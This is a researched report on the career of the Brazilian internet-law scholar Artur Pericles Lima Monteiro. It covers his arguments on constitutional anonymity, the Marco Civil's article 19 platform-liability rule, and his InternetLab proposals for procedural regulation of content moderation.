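# The career and work of Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro

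## Who is Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro, and how did he come to internet law?

Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro is a Brazilian legal scholar who works on freedom of expression, privacy, online platform regulation and AI governance. He studied law at the University of São Paulo (USP), worked at InternetLab, an independent nonprofit research center on law and technology in São Paulo, and later took up research and teaching posts at Yale University. Some biographies and course pages shorten his name to Artur Pericles.

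### Training at the University of São Paulo

In Brazil, law is an undergraduate degree, which English-language CVs usually call an LLB. Graduates who want an academic career go on to a research master's, for which they defend a dissertation before a committee, and then to a doctorate. Mariana Valente, the associate director of InternetLab, took this route at USP a few years ahead of Monteiro. She received her law degree in 2009, her master's in 2013 and her doctorate in 2018, according to her CV at the University of St. Gallen.

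Monteiro earned his LLB, MSc and doctorate in law at USP, according to *Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro*, a short biography published before spring 2024 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the free-speech center at Columbia University. His doctoral thesis was on encryption and the right to privacy. Some descriptions of him also mention graduate study at Yale, but the biography lists no Yale degree, only a lectureship, a visiting scholarship and a fellowship there.

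Monteiro began as a student of constitutional law. In the acknowledgments of his master's dissertation, *Online anonymity in Brazil*, Monteiro (2017) traces his academic ambitions to 2009, when he first attended classes taught by Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a constitutional scholar who later supervised the dissertation. He praises da Silva for taking students' ideas as seriously as those of established faculty. From his second year he also had two tutors in legal theory, Leonardo Rosa and Luciana Reis, whom he calls "vital influences". That early training in theory shows in the dissertation, which addresses an internet question but devotes a full chapter to rival philosophical accounts of why speech deserves protection.

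Monteiro came to internet law in 2012 through a student-led group at the law school, the Núcleo de Direito, Internet e Sociedade (NDIS), or group on Law, Internet and Society. Dennys Antonialli and Francisco Brito Cruz ran it together at the time, and Monteiro writes that it introduced him to research on law and technology. Brazil's Congress was then considering the bill that became the country's main internet statute, and Brito Cruz later wrote his USP master's dissertation, finished in 2015, about how that statute was drafted.

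In 2013 NDIS organized a moot court seminar, in which students argue mock cases. There da Silva drew attention to the conflict between the constitution, which forbids anonymity, and the internet, which allows people to speak without giving a name. Brazilian constitutional lawyers had mostly treated this problem as settled. Monteiro took his dissertation topic from the seminar, and he is sure that his argument also owes a great deal to how da Silva approached the question there. He defended the dissertation on October 6, 2017, and submitted a revised version in December. One of his examiners, Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza, had just co-written an account of how the same internet statute was made.

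The people around NDIS overlapped heavily with those at InternetLab, which has been active since 2014. Antonialli and Brito Cruz later directed the center. Valente, its associate director since 2014, also coordinated NDIS from that year until 2016. Jacqueline Abreu, who worked at InternetLab, discussed a very early draft of the dissertation with Monteiro, who describes their exchange on related questions as an "ongoing conversation". It seems to have lasted, as the four people he thanked for input on the substance of a January 2024 preprint on Brazilian platform law were Abreu, Brito Cruz, Valente and his old tutor, Rosa. Monteiro's own job at InternetLab therefore put him among people whose interests he already shared, and was not much of a change of direction.

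Monteiro also belonged to a second group at USP, one that did not focus on technology. Constitution, Politics and Institutions is a research group of professors, graduate students and undergraduates at the law faculty. It was founded on the complaint that legal research is "too insulated and individualistic", and its members critique one another's projects to counter this. Da Silva is one of its three professors, with Conrado Hübner Mendes and Marcos Paulo Verissimo. In 2017 Monteiro thanked the group's participants for debating his research, and an undated member list that includes his Yale titles names him as an associate fellow.

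In *Liberdade de expressão nas redes sociais*, a USP doctoral thesis on how social media companies remove content, Monteiro's colleague Nitrini (2020) singles him out among the group's members for so often being ready to discuss the research. Antonialli sat on the committee that examined Nitrini's project at its midpoint, so by then the constitutional lawyers and the internet lawyers were reading each other's work. Monteiro belonged to both groups. His subjects come from internet law, but he tends to approach them as a constitutional lawyer would, by asking what a right is for before asking what a statute permits.

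He has also worked as an attorney in Brazil on privacy and data protection, according to his Knight First Amendment Institute biography. The biography gives no firm or dates, so he may have done this before, during or after his graduate studies.

### The Brazilian law behind his work

In much of his writing, Monteiro takes a position on either a constitutional clause about anonymous speech or a 2014 internet statute.

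Article 5 of Brazil's 1988 constitution lists individual rights at length. Its item IV reads, in the translation Monteiro uses, "manifestation of thought is free, but anonymity is forbidden". He calls this the anonymity clause. Every Brazilian constitution since the end of the monarchy has contained it, except the military regime's 1967 constitution and the 1969 amendment that in effect replaced it.

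The clause could require everyone who speaks in public to put a name to what they say, or it could require something weaker, for instance that a court be able to find the speaker if the speech turns out to be unlawful. Leading Brazilian commentators have favored the stricter reading, which Monteiro calls the identification requirement, because they want speakers to be accountable. José Afonso da Silva, one of the most quoted of them, treats identification as a burden that comes with the freedom, so that a person harmed by speech knows whom to sue. Others add that anonymity is cowardly. Between them, these writers have applied the ban to books, newspapers, letters, posters and "internet messages".

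Courts have acted on this reading. In August 2014 a judge in the state of Espírito Santo issued a preliminary injunction against Secret, a mobile app that let people post and comment without showing others who they were. The judge cited cases of defamation on the app but based the decision on the anonymity clause. He ordered Apple, Google and Microsoft to withdraw the app (Microsoft's store carried a version called Cryptic) and to delete it remotely from phones that already had it. Members of Congress have relied on the clause too. One of several bills from 2017 would have required internet providers to keep each user's taxpayer number on file alongside the pages the user opened. In his dissertation, Monteiro argues against the reading of the clause that made such measures seem natural.

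The Marco Civil da Internet, Law 12.965 of 2014, sets out the rights of internet users and the duties of internet companies. People often call it Brazil's internet bill of rights or a constitution for the internet, but legally it is an ordinary statute that Congress can amend. Its unusual standing comes from the way it was made. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* (Monteiro, 2024) recounts how the Ministry of Justice ran a public consultation online for years, taking comments from civil society organizations and academics. Telecommunications companies fought the rules on net neutrality, broadcasters resisted anything that might loosen copyright, and public authorities wanted companies to store users' data for longer. The bill gained momentum after the Snowden leaks showed that US agencies had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Many participants came to regard the law as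 a settlement that nobody should lightly reopen.

Its most disputed provision is article 19, which covers a platform's liability for what its users post. As Congress passed it, the article makes a platform owe damages for a user's post only if the platform fails to comply with a court order to make the post unavailable. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbor. The order must identify the material clearly and specifically, and the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of ordinary federal law, has taken this to mean that the plaintiff must supply the web address of each post.

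Suppose a former patient uploads a video accusing a clinic of botching an operation, and the clinic tells the platform that the accusation is false. Under the original version of article 19, the platform may leave the video up without determining who is right, and it isn't liable to the clinic for doing so. The clinic can sue, and if a judge finds the video unlawful and orders its removal, the platform must take it down or become liable.

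The main alternative is notice and takedown, under which the platform can be held liable if it keeps the video up after receiving the clinic's letter. The platform seldom knows whether the patient is telling the truth, and it loses very little by deleting one video among millions, so it has a strong incentive to delete. The reformers behind article 19 believed that Brazilian case law before 2014 had this effect. Some judges had gone further and held that platforms should bear the whole risk of their users' unlawful acts, even without a complaint. An early draft of the Marco Civil contained notice and takedown, and the court-order rule was added only at the second round of public consultation, before the bill reached Congress. The court-order rule burdens people with a genuine grievance, who have to go to court and list the addresses one by one while copies of the post may be spreading.

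Some material falls outside article 19 of the Marco Civil, either because the drafters thought the rule would do too much harm there or because they lacked the votes to impose it. Article 21 applies notice and takedown to intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, if the notice comes from the victim or someone acting for the victim. Copyright was left out because rights holders had lobbied hard enough to block the bill. Congress put the question off until a copyright reform that never came, and the courts have since leaned towards notice and takedown there as well. Child sexual abuse material falls under a separate child-protection law, where a provider that ignores a notice risks criminal liability.

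The safe harbor also affects anonymity. If the platform does not have to pay damages for an unlawful post, the injured person can only sue whoever wrote it, which is of little use unless that person can be found. A lawyer who defends both article 19 and anonymous speech therefore has to explain how and when a court may unmask a user. Monteiro devoted part of the last chapter of his dissertation to this problem.

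Article 19 no longer stands as Congress wrote it. A constitutional challenge had been pending at the Supreme Court since 2017, and it became urgent after January 8, 2023, when supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed the seats of government in Brasília and many Brazilians blamed social media. A year later, with the case still undecided, Monteiro reported a widespread expectation that the justices would strike down or narrow the protection. In June 2025 they widened platforms' liability for users' illegal posts, and on June 17, 2026 they settled the final wording, which is to guide courts nationwide, as Richter reported in *STF confirma regras para responsabilizar big techs por conteúdo ilegal* (2026). The decision on the appeals was unanimous. It declares article 19 partly unconstitutional and gives platforms 60 days to adapt, according to Coutinho's *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas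 se adequarem às novas regras* (2026). The stricter regime can apply to lawsuits already under way, as Jornal de Brasília's *STF aprova ajustes em tese sobre Marco Civil da Internet* (2026) explains. Monteiro's writing on article 19 up to 2024 therefore concerns the original rule.

Besides illegal posts, platforms also act against many lawful ones that break the company's own rules. This is called content moderation. It includes the rules, the procedures for applying them, and sanctions such as removing or labeling a post, limiting how many people see it, or suspending the account. Nitrini describes how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter do this with software that checks images before they appear, automated language analysis, blocking by country, user reports, human reviewers, and ranking systems that can make a post almost invisible without deleting it.

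Article 19 determines when a platform is liable for leaving content up, so it offers little help to a user who has lost an account over a lawful joke. In 2020 Nitrini wrote that Brazilian legislation still did not directly address this problem, although a few companies' private decisions now had a large effect on public debate. He saw a danger of private censorship, but he also thought that platforms had a real need to deal with hate speech and disinformation campaigns. A legislator who takes both concerns seriously has to decide whether to tell platforms which lawful posts they may remove, or only to regulate how they decide.

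## What did his research on anonymity and encryption argue?

In his master's dissertation, Monteiro concludes that the anonymity clause does not oblige speakers to identify themselves. A court may order identification when a post has harmed someone, or when there is specific reason to suspect illegal activity, but anonymity is not unlawful in itself.

### The reading he set out to replace

Defenders of the identification requirement, such as José Afonso da Silva, want an injured person to know whom to sue. Francisco Pontes de Miranda, commenting on the 1967 constitution, went further and wanted criminal law to punish anonymity itself.

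In 2017 three members of Congress cited the anonymity clause in proposals to apply this reading to the internet. One was the bill on taxpayer numbers. Another, which its sponsor later withdrew, would have made internet providers and platforms ensure that page content carried a government-regulated digital signature. The third would have required every website, including blogs, to display who was responsible for it.

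Monteiro thinks such measures follow from the reading but would still not satisfy it. The internet lets people connect without proving who they are. To change that, Brazil would have to require real names before anyone could browse, block tools such as Tor (a network that hides where a connection comes from), and filter out anonymous material from abroad. He compares the result to wearing a badge at all times, with your name, photo and a searchable record of everything you have done and said.

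His method comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that an interpretation of the law must fit a community's existing practices and also justify them by the value they serve. Dworkin imagined a society where courtesy requires peasants to take off their hats to nobles. If its members come to believe that courtesy is really about respect for age, an old carpenter no longer has to take off his hat to a boy prince, and making him do so seems discourteous. Monteiro thinks the accepted reading of the anonymity clause can be challenged in the same way. He thinks lawyers had misread the clause all along, and that the internet made the mistake obvious rather than making a sound rule obsolete.

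He first looks for a time when Brazil put the identification requirement into practice, and the closest example he finds is the Press Act of 1967. The military dictatorship enacted it, and it stayed in force until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2009. Newspapers had to print their editor's name, broadcasters had to announce who was in charge of a news program, and the police could seize printed matter that lacked the required names. If a newspaper ran an unsigned article, the Act treated the editor of that section, or the editor-in-chief, as its author, so someone was always responsible for the text even though readers might never learn who wrote it.

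The scheme worked because there were few publishers and broadcasters to supervise. No police force could check every note, poster and conversation, or verify that the name under a text belonged to the person who wrote it. Monteiro also objects in principle. He considers it fair to hold an editor liable for a defamatory article, signed or not, because the editor chooses what to print. He sees no such justification for a rule that everyone must be identifiable whenever they express a thought, which even the dictatorship's press law did not impose, and he argues that it makes total surveillance an ideal of the constitution.

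He then turns to practices that Brazilian law accepts and the identification requirement cannot explain:

- **The secret ballot.** The constitution guarantees it, and on one interpretation of the electoral code a voter who photographs herself voting commits a crime.
- **Jury secrecy.** Seven jurors vote on unmarked ballots, and the count stops as soon as four agree, which helps to hide how each of them voted.
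- **Journalists' sources.** A newspaper may have to pay for a false story, but the privilege also shields a source who broke a duty of confidentiality by leaking a true one.
- **Anonymous crime reports.** In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled 10–1 that the police may make preliminary inquiries after an anonymous tip, though the tip alone cannot support a formal investigation or an indictment.

Anonymous crime reports matter most to the argument. The constitution spells out the other three cases, so a defender of the ban on anonymity can call them express exceptions, but no clause provides for anonymous tips. The demand for a name should also be strongest when someone is accused of a crime. Some of the justices avoided the problem by holding that reporting a crime is not an "expression of thought". Monteiro replies that the usual reasons for the ban, such as deterring false accusations and holding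 abusers accountable, apply especially strongly to tips.

Each practice has its own rationale, and he does not derive a general right to anonymity from them. He concludes only that the law allows anonymity when there is a good enough reason, so the meaning of the clause depends on what free speech is for.

### Why a missing name can be part of the message

Monteiro compares three answers. John Stuart Mill defended free speech as a route to truth, but people often hold on to false beliefs after hearing the evidence, and his argument gives little protection to a tasteless novel that makes no claim to be true. Under a second theory, which Dworkin associated with James Madison, free speech matters because citizens need it to govern themselves. This explains why officials may not censor in secret, but not why a majority may not openly vote for censorship, and it gives little protection to most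 music and poetry.

Monteiro adopts the third answer, Dworkin's own, which rests on dignity. A government may demand obedience only if it treats everyone as an equal, and it fails to do so when it silences people before making a decision that binds them. The principle extends beyond politics because each person is responsible for working out what makes her own life a success. A majority that bans expression as worthless takes that judgment away from her. The principle does not protect blackmail or knowingly false accusations, since they treat the victim's life as if it didn't matter.

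To test the theories against each other, he borrows a thought experiment from Eric Barendt, a British scholar of media law. It involves a censorship tribunal that is independent of the government, applies precise standards, holds open hearings and allows a quick appeal. Barendt does not recommend such a tribunal, but he finds it hard to say how it would be worse than punishing people after they publish. If the tribunal is honest, it does little harm to the search for truth or to self-government. Monteiro says that dignity explains why it would still be wrong, since partners who respect one another do not make each other submit their words for approval without reason for suspicion. He reads the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on unauthorized biographies in this light. The court unanimously rejected an interpretation of the civil code that let people block books about themselves, although he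 admits that the justices gave different and often conflicting theories of free speech.

This part of the argument depends heavily on Dworkin. Many constitutional lawyers instead treat every restriction as an interference with liberty and then ask whether the reasons for it are good enough. Monteiro cites his supervisor, Virgílio Afonso da Silva, for that approach. A reader who prefers it could accept everything Monteiro says about ballots and crime reports and still uphold some identification rules.

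Monteiro draws on American case law to connect free speech to anonymity. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax, signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". In 1995 the US Supreme Court sided with her, partly because anonymity protects unpopular speakers and brings more ideas into debate. Barendt objects that readers judge a claim better when they know who is making it, and that the need for protection justifies anonymity only for vulnerable people. Monteiro concedes both points but keeps another of the court's reasons, that leaving out one's name is a choice about the text, like any other decision about what to include.

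He explains this with a pianist who plays the same sonata at a recital and behind a screen at an audition. The recital audience also sees her gestures, so the performance is different. In the same way, publishing a diary under a real name is a different act from publishing it anonymously. He concludes that both identification and anonymity are expressive. The example shows convincingly that a name can change what an audience receives, but to conclude that the state may never require a name, he also needs the premise about dignity.

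Barendt also doubted that anonymous speech could help people develop as individuals, because he thought others must know the speaker to appreciate what she contributes. Monteiro thinks the internet has refuted this. He borrows the term "anonymous intimacy" from the sociologist Shanyang Zhao, who used it for people who know each other very well online without knowing each other's names. On Open Diary, a site that ran from 1998 to 2014, users wrote frankly about their deepest feelings while hiding who they were. People with depression or bipolar disorder support one another on Reddit from throwaway accounts. These examples show that anonymous speech can help people develop as individuals, though they are little evidence of how often it does.

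Anonymity is harder to defend for people who only read or browse. Monteiro admits that they express nothing by hiding their names, so he turns to privacy. Most defenses of privacy point to the bad effects of losing it. For example, the American privacy scholar Neil Richards argues that surveillance makes people afraid to explore ideas. But a surveillance program that stayed completely secret would frighten no one, and Richards's only answer is that secrets tend to leak and officials may abuse their power.

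Monteiro argues that blanket surveillance is wrong even if it works exactly as intended. He draws on the old hostility to general warrants, which let British officials search people without naming a suspect or a place. A specific warrant requires a reason to suspect someone in particular, while blanket surveillance treats everybody as a suspect and implies that citizens are unfit to run their lives without supervision. In his view, it wrongs them even if they never find out and no official misuses the data.

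He is surprisingly lenient towards the Marco Civil, which makes internet providers keep connection logs for a year and commercial platforms keep access logs for six months. He considers this compatible with dignity because different companies hold the two sets of logs, officials need a court order to see them, and anyone can still use Tor. A caucus of 211 members of Congress argued against the retention rules in a Supreme Court case that was pending when he wrote. These safeguards limit how much the state can see. But he objected to surveillance because it treats everyone as a suspect, and a law that makes companies store everyone's logs in case the police need them seems open to the same objection.

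### The Secret app and the people defamed on it

The Secret case tested these ideas on a real product, an app that connected users through their location and their phone and social media contacts. The app might show that a post came from someone in São Paulo, or from one of the reader's contacts, but nothing more about who wrote it. The judge who granted the 2014 injunction thought this concealment violated the anonymity clause.

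In July 2015 a panel of three appellate judges in Espírito Santo overturned the injunction by a majority. They accepted that the constitution bans tools that hide identity completely, but the case records suggested that Secret kept its users' IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Several commentators agreed that the app only appeared to offer anonymity and that its users were pseudonymous.

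Monteiro welcomes the result but disagrees with the reasoning. If Secret was lawful because the authorities could trace its users, a service that kept no records for tracing users would be unlawful, and the identification requirement would still apply in a milder form. In his view, the app is lawful whether or not it can trace people, and only particular posts can break the law. The Superior Electoral Court had reasoned similarly in 2010, when a prosecutor wanted an anonymous blog supporting Dilma Rousseff removed during her presidential campaign. The court held that anonymity alone did not justify removal and that the prosecutor had to show some other breach of electoral law.

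Suppose a user of Secret falsely accuses a named colleague of stealing from their employer. Monteiro argues that neither the colleague nor a prosecutor acting on her behalf can have the app banned. She can go to court over the post if she shows that it concerns her and has harmed her. The judge could then order Secret to remove it, and the original article 19 safe harbor would protect the company if it complied.

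The identification requirement has survived because of the objection that a person harmed by anonymous speech needs someone to hold liable. Monteiro agrees that she has a right to seek compensation from the author, and that this can justify unmasking. He criticizes how Brazilian courts do it. Claimants usually sue the platform, and judges order it to hand over the user's identity without giving the user a chance to respond. When João Doria, then mayor of São Paulo, sued over a Facebook event that mocked his policy on a city festival, the court was not persuaded that the event was illegal, but it cited the anonymity clause and ordered Facebook to identify the organizers anyway.

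American courts require more before they unmask a "John Doe", their name for an unknown defendant. A Virginia court in 2000 required only that the claimant act in good faith. A New Jersey court required evidence that would support the claim if nobody contested it, in a case that the software company Dendrite brought over comments on a Yahoo! message board. Delaware's Supreme Court set a still higher standard in 2005. Claimants must also make a reasonable effort to notify the anonymous user first.

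For Brazil, Monteiro tentatively suggests a procedure modeled on an old type of lawsuit. The owner of a stolen bearer bond, which is presumed to belong to whoever holds it, could sue without knowing who had it by describing the bond. The defamed colleague would likewise describe the post instead of naming a defendant. The court would ask the platform to pass on the summons. If that failed, the court would publish a notice and appoint a public defender. A user who came forward would prove to the judge that he wrote the post, then fight the case as John Doe, with his name under seal until the court had resolved it.

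This procedure is fairer than the one he criticizes, since a user who has done nothing unlawful could win without losing his anonymity. It has two gaps. Monteiro asks the claimant for evidence of harm but does not say which of the American thresholds Brazil should adopt, and a weak one would let powerful people unmask their critics almost as easily as before. He also expects users to come forward because losing by default would be worse for them, but this gives them a reason only if they expect to be found. Someone who posted through Tor could ignore the summons. His victim might get the post removed but would probably never collect damages, and on Monteiro's view the law has to accept that loss.

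### Other readings of the clause, and the doctoral thesis

Another Brazilian lawyer, Mariana Cunha e Melo, questioned the identification requirement before Monteiro did. In a 2016 book, she studied the debates of the assembly that wrote the constitution and concluded that it banned anonymity to protect honor and reputation, so anonymity should be lawful where these are not at stake. Monteiro credits her with important insight but doubts that the framers' intentions can settle the question. He adds that her rule cannot explain why voters must identify themselves at the polling station, which has nothing to do with anyone's reputation.

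A later, more practical criticism came from Wimmer and Carvalho (2022), who object in *The role and limitations of anonymity* to the assumption that a person is either fully identified or fully anonymous. They describe techniques in between, including pseudonyms, names that only certain people may see, and identities that officials can recover under set conditions. Like Monteiro, they cite the secret ballot, journalists' sources and crime hotlines as examples. They also cite ordinary legislation, noting that copyright law protects anonymous works and that the civil code gives a pseudonym used for lawful activities the same protection as a name.

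Wimmer and Carvalho reach much the same conclusion about blanket bans, but they apply proportionality, looking at the context and evidence in each case. A judge could adopt this approach more easily because it does not require accepting Dworkin's theory of democracy. But it protects anonymous speakers less firmly, since a court that weighs interests case by case may decide that identifying the speaker matters more. Monteiro offers no simple test either, and says in his conclusion that none is available.

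Monteiro's doctoral thesis was on encryption and privacy, a subject close to that of his master's dissertation, which had dealt with encryption mainly as part of how Tor and similar tools hide a user's activity. By then, Brazilian lawyers were debating encryption in its own right. *Crypto Wars e bloqueio de aplicativos* (Liguori Filho and Salvador, 2018) discussed the regulation of encryption together with the blocking of apps, and *Acesso a dados criptografados no contexto de investigações criminais* (Razera, 2021) addressed investigators' access to encrypted data. Searches for Monteiro's thesis found no title, date, supervisor or text, so this report cannot describe its argument.

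## What did he do at InternetLab, and what has he argued about regulating platforms?

Monteiro was writing for InternetLab by early 2021 and was a research coordinator for freedom of expression there in 2022. His main proposal from those years is that the law should regulate how platforms decide what to do with posts, through transparency and a right of appeal, but let them choose which lawful posts to keep or remove.

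### His post and outside roles

InternetLab's annual report for 2022 (InternetLab, 2024) lists him as *coordenador de pesquisa*, which the center translates as "head of research". An undated profile that calls him head of research on freedom of expression therefore has the title right. The report's staff list gives Iná Jost the same title. Elsewhere, the report names her as head of the freedom of expression area and does not include Monteiro among its five heads of research. It also mentions staff changes in that area in 2022, so he probably handed the post over to her that year.

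His starting date is less certain. Thiago Dias Oliva also held the title, according to an undated profile from Observatorio Legislativo CELE, *Thiago Dias Oliva*. Oliva probably held it first, as he co-wrote an InternetLab policy paper on content moderation in 2020.

InternetLab took money from companies whose conduct it studied. In 2022, Google gave it institutional funding, and Meta, Twitter and WhatsApp paid for projects. Private companies supplied 11.54% of its funding that year, and foundations supplied 66.71%. Its policy is to refuse money that favors private interests over the public interest. The funding is still relevant because Monteiro's best-known text for the center defends platforms' freedom to moderate, although it also asks for duties that would cost them money.

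His Knight First Amendment Institute biography also lists three outside roles, without dates. He belonged to the Content Governance Initiative of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which was made up of outside advisers to the company. He took part in revising the Santa Clara Principles, which set out what platforms should tell users and the public about moderation. Academics and digital rights groups in the United States first drafted the principles. He is also a country analyst for Freedom on the Net, which Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021 Acknowledgements* (2021) describes as an annual survey of internet freedom around the world.

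### The case against banning content moderation

In May 2021, a draft decree from President Bolsonaro's Ministry of Tourism became public. It would have stopped internet companies from restricting users' posts or accounts without a court order, except in listed cases. Its supporters argued that because article 19 of the Marco Civil makes platforms liable only for disobeying a court, platforms may remove content only when a court orders it. They also relied on article 8, which voids contract terms that violate free expression, and claimed that the president could specify by decree how this applied to moderation.

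Monteiro, Brito Cruz, Juliana Fonteles da Silveira and Mariana Valente answered the draft in August 2021 with *Armadilhas e caminhos na regulação da moderação de conteúdo* (roughly, "traps and ways forward in the regulation of content moderation"). They argue that Congress wrote article 19 to discourage excessive removal and left companies free to enforce their own rules. A presidential decree may only carry out a statute, and they consider the choices involved in regulating moderation far too difficult to pass off as details of article 8.

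They accept much of the complaint behind the draft. Platforms make many mistakes, explain little and have great power over public debate. InternetLab researchers had tested an AI tool for measuring "toxicity", like the ones platforms use, and found that it rated a significant number of drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. But the authors think a ban on moderation would hurt the users it was supposed to protect.

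Spam is their simplest example. An advertisement for homemade cakes is lawful, but a social network that shows its users nothing else is useless. In the first quarter of 2021, more than 80% of the channels YouTube removed broke its rules on spam, scams or deception. Spammers look for gaps in any rule, so platforms need some discretion, which a closed list of removable content would take away.

The draft also covered far more than social networks, because the Marco Civil's definition of an internet application includes almost any site. TudoGostoso, a Brazilian recipe site, would have needed a court order to delete a poem posted among the recipes. Wikipedia's editors could not have undone changes that broke the encyclopedia's standards. The authors compare a concert hall with a pop venue. People go to both for the music, but unwrapping a candy is rude at the concert hall, while singing along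 is welcome at the pop venue. Sites can likewise offer different kinds of conversation only if they can set different rules.

The draft's exceptions were hard to reconcile with the government's claim that moderation is censorship. The draft would have let platforms remove nudity, depictions of drug use and lessons in breaking into computer systems without going to court, though none of these is necessarily illegal in Brazil. If removing lawful speech is censorship, a lawful nude photograph deserves the same protection as a lawful political opinion. Monteiro and his co-authors add that human rights treaties binding on Brazil require restrictions on speech to be set out in law, so a decree could not single out these kinds of expression for weaker protection.

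Their most serious objection is the risk of government capture. Suppose a platform has to decide whether a photo of a protest glorifies a criminal organization, which was another of the exceptions. It could be punished for wrongly removing the photo or wrongly leaving it up, with penalties as severe as the end of its operations in Brazil. If the executive enforces the rule, the platform's safest course is to guess what the government would prefer. Platforms would then tend to keep posts that favor the government and remove criticism of it, even if no official asked them to.

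The draft also relied on copyright, treating every post as its author's protected work, which the platform had no right to take down. Monteiro and colleagues point out that copyright protects only works with some originality, so a tweet wishing someone a happy birthday doesn't qualify. Even if a post is an original poem, the license users grant when they sign up allows the platform to publish it but doesn't require publication.

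Instead of the decree, Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure on the eve of Independence Day in September 2021. Provisional measures have the force of law at once but lapse unless Congress approves them in time. Measure 1068 allowed social media companies to moderate only the illegal content on a list, which did not include misinformation. Congress quickly rejected it without a vote, on the same night that the Supreme Court suspended it. Bolsonaro then sent Congress a bill with the same wording, but it had made little progress by the end of 2023.

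The measure is a useful test of the report's arguments. It dealt with social media, so the examples of recipe sites and Wikipedia were weaker objections to it, and more careful drafting could have accounted for spam. The danger of capture remained because the measure again left enforcement to the executive and used vague categories. In a December 2021 article for the magazine *Rest of World*, Monteiro warned that companies would moderate "to stay on the government's good side".

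### Regulating how platforms decide

Monteiro and colleagues agree with the draft decree that users have rights against platforms. They reject the idea that Facebook and YouTube owe nobody an explanation because they own the service. They propose instead a procedural approach that draws on the Santa Clara Principles and on work by Al Sur, a coalition of Latin American digital rights groups.

If Instagram deletes a photo, it should show the user which post it removed, name the exact rule it applied, say whether software, another user or an authority flagged the post, and explain how to appeal. Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, let the user add context and give written reasons. Platforms should also publish their rules in Portuguese and disclose how many moderators work on Brazil. Companies usually gave only worldwide totals for removals, but they should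 report them by country, type of content and source of the complaint.

These duties are aimed mainly at large commercial platforms. The authors warn that very demanding rules could leave only billion-dollar companies able to comply, which would worsen the concentration of power that people complain about. They also think giving Wikipedia's editors legal claims against one another would be a mistake, because editors are more like co-authors than subjects of a ruler.

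An Instagram case from October 2020 shows why appeals are needed and how they can fall short. A Brazilian user posted photos of breast cancer symptoms for an awareness campaign. Facebook's rules expressly allowed nipples in this context, but its software removed the post. The case went to the Oversight Board, which Facebook, now Meta, had set up to review its moderation decisions independently. The company admitted the mistake before the board ruled but restored the post only in early December, after the campaign month had ended. InternetLab had told the board that such harm can be irreversible. An appeal corrects this kind of error only if it is fast, and the 2021 proposal sets no deadline.

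The approach also leaves open how far a platform's own rules may go. A company could ban all discussion of abortion and still meet the procedural requirements, as long as it gave every affected user a clear notice and a fair appeal. Monteiro later described two other approaches in his 2024 chapter on the Marco Civil. In one, courts would review the reasons platforms give for their decisions. In the other, the law would also limit platforms' freedom to write rules against protected speech. He doesn't choose between them. He observes that Brazilian users often win when they sue to get posts or accounts back, but that courts usually decide these cases without explaining what free speech rights a user has against a company.

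The 2021 report says enforcement must be independent of the government but is cautious about creating a new agency. The European Union was planning national coordinators modeled on its data protection authorities. Brazil's own data protection authority was supposed to be independent, yet the law that created it attached it to the president's office. The report therefore suggests first trying codes of conduct, or stronger forums that include government, companies and civil society. This avoids giving power to a weak regulator, but the report does not explain who would make a large platform obey a code it disliked.

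### Meta and the January 8 attack

Monteiro applied the same demand for transparency to Meta after the January 8 attack in Brasília. On March 23, 2023, he sent the Oversight Board a public comment on a Facebook video that Meta had left up, in which a Brazilian general urged people to "hit the streets" and go to Congress and the Supreme Court.

He compared Meta's conduct in Brazil with its response to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. After the Capitol attack, Meta made substantial policy changes, including to design and to how it ranked content, and senior executives such as Mark Zuckerberg took part in the announcements. In Brazil he found no comparable changes and very little public communication. Almost three months after the attack there, he wrote, outsiders could not say for certain "even what the policy was and when".

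Monteiro notes in the 2024 chapter that the board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up. The ruling supports his view that something had gone wrong, but it concerned only one video and cannot show that Meta treated the two countries unequally. He based his comparison on what Meta disclosed, and the company may have done more in Brazil than it announced. Nobody outside the company could check, which is a good reason for the reporting duties he had proposed in 2021.

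### How the Marco Civil lost ground

*The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?*, published by Cambridge University Press, covers the law as of December 2023, with an addendum from 2024. Article 19 always had exceptions for intimate images, copyright and child sexual abuse material, but Monteiro argues that other areas of law were now displacing the article even where its text still applied.

Electoral law is his most detailed example. Ten days before the presidential runoff of October 2022, the Superior Electoral Court passed a resolution against disinformation. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president, cited a 47% increase in disinformation reports sent to platforms since the first round. The resolution gave platforms two hours to obey the court's removal orders, instead of the usual 24, and set fines of up to 150,000 reais, more than 100 times the monthly minimum wage. The court's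 president could order the removal of content "identical" to material the court had already ruled illegal, without a request from anyone, and could suspend a platform for up to 24 hours if it repeatedly disobeyed.

The resolution still required a court order, so it formally followed article 19. In practice, one of the court's own departments searched for posts and compiled over 200 links before the runoff. Moraes ordered the removal of 135, choosing posts with more than 500 engagements or from accounts with more than 5,000 followers. The order suggests that "identical" content did not have to be the same video, image or text.

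After the election, he had the accounts of Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress, blocked because she had encouraged truck drivers who were obstructing highways. Another order covered dozens of accounts that had shared her content. At least two belonged to people who had shared it to criticize her, and the court took three months to lift those blocks.

Those two accounts show that rapid removal can go wrong even when a judge orders it. How often this happened is unknown because the court sealed the proceedings and refused to release even general figures. Monteiro knew of at least four orders under the resolution and no temporary bans. The Supreme Court voted 9–2 against suspending the resolution, stressing deference to the electoral court and the need to curb electoral disinformation.

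President Lula's government also turned to consumer law. After a series of school shootings in early 2023, the justice ministry authorized its consumer department to bring proceedings against social media platforms that failed in a "general duty of safety and care" over content encouraging such attacks. The ministry could avoid article 19 because that article covers only civil liability. The ministry later said it had requested the removal of "hundreds" of posts, accounts and channels, but it refused to release the risk assessments that companies had sent it. The 2021 warning about capture applies here too, because the officials pressing the platforms still answered to the president, even though this government wanted more content removed rather than less.

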